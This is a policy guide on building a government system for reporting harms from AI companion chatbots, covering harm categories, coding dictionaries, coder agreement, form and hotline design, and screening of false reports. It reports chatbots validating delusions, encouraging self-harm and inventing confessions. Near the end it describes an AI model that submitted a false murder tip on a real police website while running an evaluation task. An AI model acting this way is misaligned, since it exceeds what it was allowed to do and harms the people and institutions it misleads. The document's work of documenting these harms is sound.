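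Makers of mental health software have had little guidance on what to report. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), published that August, gives examples of serious incidents for companies whose products count as medical devices:

- A therapy chatbot responds dangerously, for instance by enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions.
- Virtual reality equipment fails during therapy and leaves the patient disoriented, anxious or with worse symptoms.
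- An AI assessment is wrong and leads to a misdiagnosis or unsuitable treatment.

Each example joins a fault to its result, which helps a manufacturer recognise what it has to report. A coder should record the two separately. If a doctor notices the wrong assessment before treatment starts, the fault is the same but the patient is unharmed.

The MHRA also cites a 2023 review of trials of digital mental health products, in which only 26% of the trials reported adverse events in the main publication of their results. Researchers also differed in how they judged whether an event was serious, related to the product or expected. Those running the other trials may have seen no adverse events, published them elsewhere or never looked, so the figure does not measure how many products harmed someone or how many were safe. An office writing its own definitions therefore has no well-tested list of expected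 harms to copy.

### Where the categories can come from

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a good starting point for chatbot behaviour. The researchers downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. They used software to read the text in users' screenshots, and collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with 10,149 users.

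They began with categories from general lists of AI harms, such as emotional harm and financial loss. After two researchers had coded 400 entries, the team found that these categories concentrated on outcomes and missed problems specific to relationships, such as manipulation and infidelity. They rebuilt the scheme around what the chatbot did and ended up with 13 behaviours in six groups:

| Group | Behaviours | Share of harmful instances |
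|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | False claims about facts or about the chatbot itself | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse, biased opinion | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging, acting out or trivialising either one | 7.4% |
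| Privacy violations | Breaching the user's privacy, or implying it | 4.1% |

These shares describe what people chose to post, so they are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The overall share of excerpts with harmful behaviour is also uncertain. The researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behaviour in 454 (22.7%). GPT-4o then coded the remaining 33,390, and the share for the whole collection was 29.3%. A random sample should give a share close to that of the whole collection, so GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely than the people did.

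Still, the list is useful because it includes behaviour that a general list of AI harms would leave out. One user was deeply hurt when a Replika described sexual encounters with others, which would mean nothing coming from a customer service bot. The list also shows why behaviour needs a separate field from effect and seriousness. Zhang and colleagues counted a Replika's claim that the French Open is a golf tournament as misinformation, the same category as false beliefs about vaccines, so only the fields for effect and seriousness can distinguish the two.

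The list needs additions, though, because the posts end in early 2023 and the 13 behaviours do not include agreeing with a delusion. Morrin and colleagues' raters found that a chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions.

Zhang and colleagues also assigned the chatbot one of four roles, according to who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. It is a "perpetrator" if it insults the user unprompted, and an "instigator" if it brings up drug use and makes it sound attractive. If the user raises the subject, the chatbot is a "facilitator" when it helps or joins in, and an "enabler" when it encourages the idea or lets it pass. Recording who raised a dangerous subject is useful because the remedy may differ. A company can stop its chatbot from bringing up self-harm, but it cannot stop users from doing so. The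 labels are less suitable for a government database, because "perpetrator" sounds like a verdict and a parent who has seen three screenshots may not know who started the exchange. Staff could instead record who raised the subject and whether the chatbot discouraged it, ignored it, encouraged it or took part, with "unknown" allowed for either question.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) introduces a scheme for coding each vulnerable disclosure by a user together with the chatbot's response. This is sensible because a message such as "I'm behind you whatever you decide" is kind to someone changing jobs but dangerous to someone planning suicide. The coder should record both the disclosure and the response when the office has the chat log.

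Harm is also hard to distinguish from affection. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) listed 35 harms and 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, then looked for both in 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by adults. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. The most common reliance behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when one user asked to hear about its "life as a spy". An office that counted these behaviours as harm would conclude that most companion users had been harmed.

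Even this careful scheme has overlapping codes. Dependency appears among the harms and emotional dependence among the reliance behaviours, while anger, sadness, distress and "negative emotions" each have their own code. Thirteen of the 35 harms never occurred in the conversations. A small office would do better with perhaps ten harms that its staff can tell apart, and could add others when they appear in reports.

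Nguyen and colleagues also coded an outcome as harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, for instance because the chatbot's messages had made it worse. An intake system should not copy this rule. If a reporter describes a divorce, the coder should record a divorce and leave its cause to a later assessment. Otherwise each coder judges causation before anyone has gathered the evidence, and analysts cannot see which cases the coder left out.

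Two other studies suggest optional fields for the companion's role and for harm caused by safety interventions. *Frictionless Love* (2026) extracted 10,852 harms that users described in their posts and found that they varied with the role the companion played, such as romantic partner, soulmate or coach. In the interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), some users counted "stigmatizing safety interventions" among the harms they had suffered. Coders need a place to record such complaints, for example when a lonely person mentions sadness and feels humiliated by the automated warning that follows.

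### What MedDRA offers

People do not write in categories. For medicines, regulators handle this with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which connects everyday phrases to standard terms. It has five levels. In the example given by Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, a patient reports feeling "queasy":

1. The coder finds the lowest level term that is closest to the patient's word.
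2. That term belongs to the preferred term "Nausea", which stands for a single medical concept.
3. "Nausea" belongs to the high level term "Nausea and vomiting symptoms".
4. The high level group term above it is "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms".
5. At the top is the system organ class "Gastrointestinal disorders".

The coder chooses only the lowest-level term, and the dictionary links it to the broader categories. An analyst can then count cases of nausea, or all digestive complaints, without reading the reports again. The lowest level includes different wordings for the same condition, so "joint inflammation" leads to "Arthritis" (Sharma, 2021, *Introduction to MedDRA*). The public doesn't have to learn the dictionary. In Australia, for example, reports receive their MedDRA terms before they enter the regulator's database, according to the TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities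 (MedDRA)*.

A state office does not need anything so large. MedDRA has about 27,000 preferred terms and 90,000 lowest level terms, according to LIMSWiki. It already covers psychiatric symptoms, self-harm and injuries, so the office can use its terms for effects on health and write a short dictionary of its own for everything else. Three levels would probably be enough. These entries are invented:

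| Reporter's words | Specific term | Group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He sat up with her till five every morning" | Chatbot use through the night | Excessive use | Dependency |
| "I cried for a week after they changed him" | Grief after a product change | Loss of a companion | Dependency; product changes |
| "It told her the pills were poison" | Advice to stop prescribed medicine | Harmful health advice | Chatbot behaviour |

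The grief entry belongs to two classes, as terms in MedDRA can. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by staff of the organisation that maintains the dictionary, explains that a term can have a primary place and several secondary ones, so that a search starting from any of them will find it. MedDRA also has ready-made searches that gather terms from different classes. A dictionary of AI companion harms could have one for suicide risk that collects suicidal thoughts, self-harm, goodbye messages and chatbot replies that encouraged any of these.

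Maintenance matters at least as much as structure. MedDRA's users can propose changes, medical reviewers assess them, and a new version comes out every March and September. Version 23.0, released on 1 March 2020, had no terms for COVID-19, so the organisation released 68 on 19 April instead of waiting for September. Most proposals in such systems do not succeed. IMDRF (2026) accepted 128 of the 380 requests to change its device terms in the latest yearly round.

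An office could review everything under "other" once a month and add a term when several reports describe the same unlisted harm. It should store the dictionary version with each code and keep the original narrative, so that staff can recode old reports. Without recoding, if "grief after a product change" entered the dictionary in June, a chart would show no such grief before June, and the harm would look new.

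### Dependency, lost companions, third parties and near misses

Someone who gradually becomes dependent over a year has no date of injury to report. Morrin and colleagues used definitions of intensive and compulsive use that an office could adopt. Use was intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that ran overnight or for at least eight hours. It was compulsive if the person had impaired control over it and also either put it ahead of other activities or continued despite recognising the harm. Staff can also record the month when the reporter first noticed a problem and whether it continues. If the reporter writes again in six months, the office should update the existing case rather than open a second one.

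The harms reported also differ by who is reporting. Users described compulsive use in 21.1% of their reports, compared with 4.4% of reports from relatives or friends. Intensive use showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 14.7% of users' reports and 31.1% of those from relatives or friends. Part of the gap may exist because the two groups answered different questions. It may also reflect what each group can observe, since a wife can see how many hours her husband spends on his phone but not how often he has tried to stop.

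When a product changes, the distress comes from the company's decision rather than from anything in a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on Soulmate, a companion app whose users reported grief, anxiety and lost sleep when it shut down. The behaviour field therefore needs a branch for company actions, such as an update, a product withdrawal, a suspended account or a safety message.

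A single product decision can also help some users and hurt others. Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, after users complained of unwanted sexual advances, and restored it for some users a month later. An office taking reports at the time might have heard from people distressed by the advances and from people who missed the feature. If it had filed both kinds of report under "sexual content", it could not have told whether the change helped. Coders also need to know when products changed, which companies do not always announce. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) recommends that states require companies to document changes to their models.

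Harm to third parties needs its own record, as in the case of the flatmate. Device regulators allow for this by reading "patient" broadly to include, as IMDRF's *Annex A* (2026) says, the user, the operator and any other person affected. Without a limit, one report could produce many records, since a divorce affects children, grandparents and friends. A workable rule is to open a record only for someone whose own injury or loss appears in the report. A mother who files a report would also count as an affected person if she said she had stopped sleeping and seen a doctor about it, but not if she only mentioned being worried.

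Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them in its definition of an incident, while the OECD calls them hazards. They are worth collecting because they show the same faults as injuries, and there may be many more of them. ChatGPT advised the son in Utah against taking his medication. If he had kept taking it and had otherwise been well, his mother's complaint would have described a near miss.

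Almost any bad reply could conceivably have led to a death, so coders should not guess at the worst outcome. They can enter "none so far" as the effect, leave seriousness blank, and record what prevented harm, for instance that the user ignored the advice or that a friend stepped in. If most near misses ended well only because a relative happened to look at the user's phone, users who live alone may be at greater risk.

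### Testing whether coders agree

A definition is useful only if two people who read the same report independently choose the same code. An office can test this before it opens to the public, using invented reports or real ones from another organisation. Suppose that two coders sort 100 reports by whether they involve self-harm, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
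|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 reports, or 85%. But they would have agreed on many of them even if both had answered at random. Coder A says yes to 30% and Coder B to 25%, so by chance both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% and both would say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Together that makes 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

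κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 reports, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.80.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare harms, which are often the ones an office cares about most. Morrin and colleagues' raters agreed on 93.5% of reports when they coded harm to others, yet kappa was only 0.27. This can happen when almost all the agreement is on reports without the harm. In another invented example, two coders agree that 93 of 100 reports involve no harm to others and that one does. They disagree on the other six, with each coder finding harm in three. Agreement is 94%, but chance agreement is 92.3%, so kappa is about 0.22. The coders agree on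 only one of the seven reports in which at least one of them found harm to others.

The same raters agreed perfectly on death by suicide, which is hard to misread. Kappa was 0.52 for the presence of delusions and 0.35 for whether the person had become mentally ill for the first time. A short account from a relative often lacks the facts needed to answer these two questions. More training for coders would not supply those facts, so the office would have to ask the reporter for them.

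Many researchers are satisfied with a kappa somewhat above 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues' coders exceeded 0.67 in every category. A single threshold makes little sense for an office, however, because some codes have greater consequences than others. Some disagreement is acceptable on a code used for an annual summary. But when someone will telephone a family today based on a code, one coder's "yes" should be enough to trigger the call, and a third person can settle the code afterwards.

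When coders disagree too often about a code, they should review the reports on which they differed, rewrite the definition with examples of what does and does not count, and test it again on reports they have not seen. Zhang and colleagues used 400 new reports for this second test. Reusing the old reports would mostly test whether the coders remembered the discussion.

Language models can do some of the coding, but test results can overstate how well they do it. Nguyen and colleagues judged that models performed satisfactorily on 12 of their 14 reliance behaviours, in test sets where one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose a model catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In such a test set, 69% of its flags would be correct, but only 8% would be correct if one message in 100 showed the behaviour. The models also found no examples of the two rarest behaviours.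 An office could let a model suggest codes, as long as people also read the reports in which it found nothing.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong. If the definition of self-harm leaves out starvation, both will code a teenager who stopped eating as "no", and kappa will not detect the mistake. An office can catch such errors by having a clinician phone a small sample of reporters who have agreed to further contact, take a full history, and compare it with the codes.

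## Writing the form and the hotline script

Coders can work only with what reporters tell them, so the office needs to decide what to ask and the minimum information it will accept. Drug regulators require very little. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, a valid report needs four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine, and an adverse event or similar observation.

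To count a patient or reporter as "identifiable," staff only have to establish that the person is real. For a patient, an age group or a sex is enough, so "a teenage boy" qualifies. If a report mentions only "twenty patients," someone must first connect an event to one of them. Reporters can stay anonymous if staff know that a real person sent the report. A username alone is not enough for either the patient or the reporter.

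The four elements need some changes for AI companions:

- The patient becomes the person affected, who may be someone other than the user.
- The medicine becomes any chatbot that someone used as a companion, including a general assistant.
- The event can be something the chatbot wrote, such as a sexual message to a child, even if no injury has followed.
- The reporter can be anyone with first-hand knowledge of at least part of the story.

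The last change, asking how the reporter knows each important fact, matters most. The European Medicines Agency treats second-hand reports as incomplete, but relatives of companion users rarely have first-hand knowledge of everything. A mother may have seen her son's injury but not the conversation. Recording whether she saw each thing herself, heard it from someone or read it in the chat is better than classifying her whole report as second-hand.

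If one of the four elements is missing, staff should try to get it before setting the report aside, as drug companies are required to do.

### What patients report that doctors do not

Britain opened the Yellow Card scheme to patients in October 2005. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared the 5,180 reports that patients sent over the next two years with 20,949 from health professionals. They also read a smaller selection closely, which is the source of the two rows on impact:

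| | Patients | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
| Described an emotional impact | 34% | 7% |
| Described a social impact | 27% | 7% |
| Included a reaction that the regulator classed as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Said the reaction led to hospital care | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Median delay before reporting | 104 days | 28 days |

Patients' reports also helped to find new patterns. When the researchers combined them with the professionals' reports, they found 508 statistical signals that neither set had produced alone, but lost 186 that the professionals' reports had produced. The signals were unconfirmed leads for investigating possible risks.

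The delay matters for form design, although more than 60% of patient reports lacked the dates needed to calculate it. Someone who reports an event three months later may not remember the day, so the form should accept approximate dates such as "early May" or "around Easter".

Patients' reports are also fairly complete. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,897 British and Canadian reports on diabetes medicines, checking how many of the expected details each contained. Reports that consumers sent straight to the regulator contained 80% of them in Britain and 82% in Canada, and health professionals' reports contained 82% in both countries. Reports that came through drug companies contained only 69% in Britain and 57% in Canada. The public databases did not include the time between starting the medicine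 and the reaction, so the comparison leaves out one of the most useful details. Still, it suggests that an office should hear from users and families directly and not rely on chatbot companies to pass complaints on.

Reports from users and relatives will probably matter even more for AI companions than patient reports do for medicines, because a doctor knows what she prescribed but may never learn that her patient talks to a chatbot every night. She can still supply the diagnosis and the dates of a hospital stay. Avery and colleagues recommended collecting similar information from patients and professionals, especially on seriousness, so one form with a few extra questions for professionals makes more sense than two forms.

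### What an extra question costs

Drug safety researchers have a tool called vigiGrade that gives a rough idea of which details are worth asking for. A report starts with a score of 1. It loses half its score if the time to onset is missing, 30% if the age, sex, outcome or reason for taking the medicine is missing, and 10% for each of several other gaps. The penalties multiply, so a report without the time to onset or the outcome scores

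0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

A report with a completeness score of 0.8 or more counts as well documented. In *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*, Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2025) applied an adapted version of the score to German reports, including 121,144 from consumers. Assessors could not judge the cause in 204 of a sample of 479 reports, and those 204 tended to have lower scores. Consumers' reports about people aged 20 or under tended to be less complete than those about adults up to 60, which is a concern for an office that expects many reports about teenagers.

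For AI companions, time to onset is the gap between when the person started using the chatbot and when the problem began. The reason for taking the medicine becomes the reason for using the chatbot, and the dose becomes the hours of use.

Each question will lose some reporters, but the best evidence on how many comes from surveys, not complaint forms. SurveyMonkey's *Survey Science*, which uses data from 2009 and 2010, reports that drop-off rose most steeply with each added question up to the fifteenth. Longer and more difficult surveys also had lower completion rates in *Examining Completion Rates in Web Surveys via Over 25,000 Real-World Surveys*. To see how small losses add up, suppose that 1% of the people still filling in a form give up at each question. This rate is invented. Of 1,000 people who start, the number who finish would be:

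- 12 questions: 1,000 × 0.99^12 ≈ 886
- 40 questions: 1,000 × 0.99^40 ≈ 669

The 28 extra questions would cost 217 reports, or nearly eight each.

The people who give up may also be the ones the office most needs to hear from. In focus groups that the MHRA commissioned on digital mental health products, one participant said that raising a concern "would be a hard thing to do if you were in a bad place". *Quality of Spontaneous Reports of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that, at one regional drug safety unit, reports of serious reactions were more likely than others to be incomplete. In a survey by Avery and colleagues, 93% of patients found the Yellow Card fairly or very easy to complete, but the survey included only people who had submitted one, not those who had given up halfway.

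Compulsory questions particularly risk making people abandon the form. In *Consumers’ experiences and perspectives on reporting adverse drug reactions using digital tools*, a participant warned that unclear options could lead to "the person stopping there and not even submitting the form". Others suggested leaving details for a follow-up. However, the European Medicines Agency encourages companies to use a targeted questionnaire, preferably at the time of the first report, so that the clinical information is relevant and complete.

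An office can do both by letting people submit early. The reporter answers six short questions and sends the report. The next page confirms that it has arrived and offers the optional questions, so anyone who stops there has still made a report. The office can then record where people stop, and drop or reword the questions where the most people do.

### The form in order

The table follows the order of the form. The last column is a judgement based on how much effort or distress a question is likely to involve, because survey averages don't show the burden of a particular question.

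| Part | Required | Optional | Likely cost of asking more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Is anyone in danger now? | Number for an urgent call | High, because a person in crisis may leave |
| Who is reporting, and for whom | Self or someone else; age group of the person affected | Sex, relationship, whether the person knows about the report | Low, if people can tick a box |
| Narrative | What happened? | Prompts about dates and other events | High, if there is a minimum length |
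| Product | Name, or "I don't know" | When use began, hours of use, reason for use | Moderate, because people must look things up |
| Outcome | Nothing | Hospital care, effect on daily life, how the person is now | Moderate, because the answers can be painful |
| Evidence | Nothing | Screenshots or a chat log | High, because people must find and reread them |
| Consent to contact | Yes or no | Phone, email, a safe time to call | High, if the office refuses anonymous reports |
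| What happens next | Nothing | A copy of the report | None |

The form should show crisis numbers above the first question. In March 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State listed a complaints number and an email address on its chatbot page, but no crisis line. An American form should tell people to call 911 if someone's life is in danger, and to call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis line, if someone is thinking about suicide. It should also state when staff will next read the reports. If the reporter answers yes to the danger question, the page should repeat the numbers, offer an urgent call if the office can make one, and let the person continue. Some companion users feel humiliated by automated safety warnings, and a form that closes when they mention suicide would probably have a similar effect.

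The second part should include an option for "the person has died", so that a bereaved father isn't asked how his daughter is sleeping now.

Participants in the MHRA's focus groups expected relatives to get the user's consent before reporting. Asking for consent is a reasonable courtesy between adults, but requiring it would exclude reports about people who have died and many who are too ill to agree. The office can ask whether the user knows about the report and whether staff may contact them, and accept the report whatever the answers.

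The free-text box for the narrative comes before the detailed questions because a list of harms suggests answers. A few prompts below the box can help: when the person began using the chatbot, when the reporter first noticed a change, what else was going on at the time, and what has happened since. The prompt about what else was going on is the easiest to leave out, but without it most people will describe only the chatbot. The box should be large, because patients interviewed by Avery and colleagues wanted more space for free text on the paper form.

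The outcome questions should cover daily life as well as hospital care. In the Yellow Card data, 44.8% of patients' reports described a reaction bad enough to affect everyday activities.

Participants in the MHRA's groups thought requiring screenshots could put people off. The form should therefore ask only whether the reporter has any, and advise them to save the conversation before deleting the app. It should also tell people not to upload sexual images of anyone under 18, since sending them can be a crime. Instead, it should direct them to the CyberTipline, the US national reporting service for child sexual exploitation.

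People will want to know what happens to their report. Avery and colleagues found that 32.9% of patient reporters expected feedback and 60.8% would have liked it. One of the MHRA's participants compared the Yellow Card site to a black box and asked, "What happens next? Do they reply?" The last page should give a reference number, the date by which someone will read the report, and a plain statement of what the office cannot do, such as arrange treatment or win compensation.

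The introduction should be equally plain. The MHRA's participants couldn't tell that the Yellow Card site covered digital mental health products, because nothing on the front page suggested it. Naming a few products, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, would show people that their report belongs there. The introduction should also say honestly how long reporting will take. According to *Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code*, people quit quickly when a survey takes longer than promised, and respondents in one study considered about 10 minutes ideal.

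### The hotline

A phone line may get few calls. Only 6.3% of the Yellow Card patients in Avery and colleagues' survey had reported by phone. Phone reporters had a median age of 63, compared with 50 for online reporters, so the line may mainly reach older relatives. It also suits people who cannot face filling in a form. Some of the MHRA's participants wanted a helpline that would both support callers and record what had happened, which the Yellow Card scheme does not do.

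A caller won't tell the story in the order of the form, and the operator shouldn't force it. A script could run like this:

1. Ask, "Are you or anyone else in danger right now?"
2. Give the name of the office, explain that you will write down the account, and say when you would have to tell someone else.
3. Ask, "What happened?" and let the caller talk.
4. Fill in the form from what the caller has said, and ask only about the gaps.
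5. Read the account back and correct it.
6. Ask whether someone may call again, and explain what happens next.

The European Medicines Agency tells companies to keep the reporter's own words and avoid inferences. If a caller says the chatbot "got inside his head", the operator should record that phrase, not "psychological manipulation". Any opinion the operator adds belongs in a separate field.

**A caller at risk.** If a caller mentions wanting to die, the operator should ask directly about suicide. Research has not found that asking plants the idea, though new staff often worry that it will. The operator then takes a callback number and a location, explains what will happen, and calls the crisis line with the caller still connected. She introduces the caller in a sentence or two, so he doesn't have to start over, and stays on until the counsellor is talking to him. If he refuses and his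 life is in immediate danger, she calls 911. She can take the report another day. The office should agree on this procedure with its local crisis centre and test it regularly, because a transfer that ends in a queue or a dead line could be worse than none. Relatives can also call 988 for advice.

**Children.** Few teenagers are likely to call. Teenagers in the MHRA's focus groups said they would probably tell a teacher or another trusted adult and were extremely unlikely to use a separate online channel, so the office should make sure schools know about the line. If a child calls, the operator should listen before asking about parents, because requiring their permission would stop a child who is afraid of them from speaking. The operator can ask whether there is an adult the child trusts and offer to help the child talk to that person, but must not promise to keep everything secret.

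**Callers who may be delusional.** Some callers will believe that the chatbot is conscious, that it has chosen them for a mission, or that someone is hunting them, as one person who wrote to the FTC did. The operator should neither agree nor argue. The chatbot may have agreed with the caller for weeks, and an official who did the same would make the problem worse. Arguing may end the call. She can respond to the fear instead, with something like "That sounds frightening. Have you slept?" She will learn more about the danger by asking about sleep, food, medication and who else is at home than by asking about the belief. She should still take the report, because a caller with a false belief can still be right about what the chatbot wrote. Hardin announced that Florida plans to train crisis counsellors, and the same training would be useful for operators.

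**Suspected child abuse.** Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and some states, including Florida, extend the duty to everyone. The office's lawyers need to determine before the line opens whether the duty covers its hotline operators, which depends on the state and the job. The duty usually applies once a person reasonably suspects abuse, even without proof.

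These laws mostly concern abuse by parents and other carers, so a chatbot's sexual messages alone may not trigger the duty. But children tell companions things they tell nobody else, and a chat log may describe violence at home or show that an adult has been using the app to reach the child. The operator should write down what she heard and report it to the state's child protection line, without questioning the child in detail. Staff who read web reports and uploaded chat logs need the same instructions.

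### Positive and neutral accounts

Frazier's proposed hotline would also collect good and neutral experiences. The MHRA's participants similarly wanted a single channel for good and bad experiences, which they thought would attract more people, worry users less and give a fuller picture than a channel for complaints alone.

But most of them were imagining feedback inside an app. A developer can ask every hundredth user how things are going and knows how many people saw the question. A state office hears only from people who choose to contact it, so 300 favourable accounts and 100 complaints would not mean that three-quarters of users are happy.

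The case is stronger for asking people who report harm whether the chatbot also helped them. Many accounts will be mixed. A widow might report that her chatbot got her through the winter and then persuaded her to stop seeing her sister. Users who are still attached to a chatbot may also be more willing to report a problem if they can say what they value about the chatbot. One optional question is enough: "Did the chatbot help in any way?" If someone sends only praise, staff can thank them and store the message separately so it does not affect the counts of harm.

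### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. On 2 June 2026, a mother reports that her 16-year-old son stopped sleeping and harmed himself after months of using a companion app called Larkmoor.

Suppose first that the state has a poor form. The main question is "How did the AI product harm your child?" She must choose one harm from a list, the date field fills itself in, and nothing invites her to leave a phone number. She writes:

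> An AI app got my son addicted. He stopped sleeping and then he hurt himself. It turned him against us. These things should be illegal.

The harm is "addiction" and the date is 2 June, the day she filled in the form. The report has a patient, a reporter and an event, but "an AI app" does not identify a product, and staff have no way to ask her which one it was. Adapting vigiGrade, the report lacks the time to onset, the boy's age, the outcome, the reason for use and the amount of use:

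0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

With a better form, the same mother, who knows the same facts, writes:

> My son is 16. He started using Larkmoor in January, after his best friend moved away. He talked to a character called Juno, and by March he was staying up until two or three most nights to do it. He was worried about exams too, and he had some anxiety last year. In the first week of May he hardly slept. On 11 May he cut his arm, and he was in hospital for two nights. Afterwards I read some of the chat. He had told Juno he wanted to hurt himself. It said it understood and asked him to stay and talk. I didn't see it tell him to get help. We deleted the app on 14 May. He is sleeping better now, but he is also off school and seeing a counsellor.

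She adds in the optional questions that she has four screenshots, that her son knows about the report, and that staff may call her in the evening. She saw the injury herself but knows about the conversation only from the parts she read.

This version includes every detail the adapted score counts, so it gets a 1. The score measures only completeness, so she could still be wrong about the dates. This version is also a weaker accusation than the first, because it mentions the exams, the lost friend, the earlier anxiety and the counsellor. An analyst will need all four to judge whether Larkmoor contributed to what happened.

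## Checking reports for fakes, duplicates and errors

The Larkmoor mother's second account gets full marks for completeness, but a hoaxer could write one that scores just as well. When staff check a report they need to keep three questions apart, because each calls for different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that helps | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Did a real person send this? | An answer at the phone number or email address on the form | Fluent or clumsy writing |
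| Did the event happen? | A hospital letter, a school record, a second witness | How sincere the reporter sounds |
| Did the chatbot write what the report alleges? | The full chat log, the company's own records | The chatbot's answer when someone asks it about the incident |

The answers can differ within one report. In one of the FTC complaints that FedScoop posted, a user accused ChatGPT of sending threats that included images of an electric chair and a noose. The user attached links to the conversations, so an investigator could check them even if staff suspected a hoax. Another user wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed that OpenAI stole the user's ideas. The user may be sincere and the conversations genuine, but the confession is worthless as evidence of theft, because a language model can generate a confession to almost anything and does not normally have access to the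 company's records.

An office should accept a report before answering any of these questions. Demanding proof would exclude many true reports along with the false ones. The Larkmoor family deleted the app three days after the boy's injury, and a bereaved father may not know the password to his daughter's phone. The remaining reports would come mostly from families who save records or have lawyers. Staff can mark each answer as confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted, and update it later. Analysts looking for a new harm can then use every plausible report, while prosecutors can ask for only the confirmed ones.

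### Hoaxes, templates and AI agents

A public form can attract thousands of false entries within days. In May 2024 Utah's State Auditor opened a form, required by a new law, for complaints that government bodies were breaking the state's restrictions on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Opponents of the law flooded it with false entries. Within three weeks staff had screened more than 12,000 entries and kept five for closer review, according to the Utah State Auditor's *State Auditor Provides Update for Screened HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). The auditor, John Dougall, told Utah News Dispatch that most of the fakes were easy to screen out, but a few hundred looked more legitimate until staff checked the facts.

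None of the five complaints described a clear violation, but they were worth following up. Investigators could not substantiate a complaint about the Department of Corrections, but they found that it lacked the privacy plan the law required. A sixth complaint revealed the same gap at the state Capitol, according to the Utah State Auditor's *Office of the State Auditor Completes Investigation of Two HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). If the office had closed the form or required proof, it would probably have missed both gaps.

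Teenagers may fill in a form about chatbots for fun. Florida school officials told the Daily Dot that students mostly sent nonsense through a state app for reporting threats, although reports on the app also led to the arrest of a 14-year-old.

Prank calls do more immediate damage than prank entries, because each one occupies an operator while a real caller waits. In 2017 protesters called a federal hotline about crimes by immigrants to report space aliens. Internal emails later revealed that the calls had overwhelmed the service, although an agency spokesperson had denied any disruption (Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017)). Operators also can't assume that a voice belongs to a person. Motherboard linked dozens, and potentially hundreds, of false threats against American schools and other places to one caller who used a computer-generated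 voice.

Template complaints are harder to classify because a real person usually sends them. Against Behavioral Surveillance's *Complaint toolkit* provides ready-made complaints to state attorneys general about the software that AI companies use to detect signs such as emotional dependency. The user fills in a few blanks, including the name of the chatbot, and pastes the text into the state's form. The toolkit says this takes five minutes, treats personal experience as optional, and tells users that attorneys general "look for volume".

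An unaltered copy of that text describes no adverse event. Staff should log it as an opinion about policy, count how many people sent it, and leave it out of the case counts, because a campaign could distort comparisons between products. But if a sender adds that a chatbot interrupted a conversation about her dead husband with a wellness check and left her feeling humiliated, she has reported an event, and staff should record it separately. The toolkit also supplies a sample experience about "unsolicited wellness check-ins", so if many senders describe that experience in the same words, staff should call some of them.

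Some messages are sent in the names of people who know nothing about them. CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, generated more than 20,000 comments to a Southern California air quality agency that was considering limits on gas appliances. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General* (2026). Three denials are too few to establish how many of the comments were false, but even these would have gone unnoticed if staff had not contacted the senders.

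A false report can also arrive without anyone planning it. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went into the site's records marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it 81 days later when Anthropic told them.

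Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. That seems fair for a single tip that nobody acted on. A false report about a companion could be harder to catch than a false murder tip, which detectives can compare with the facts of the case. An intake office has no case file for checking a story of private distress.

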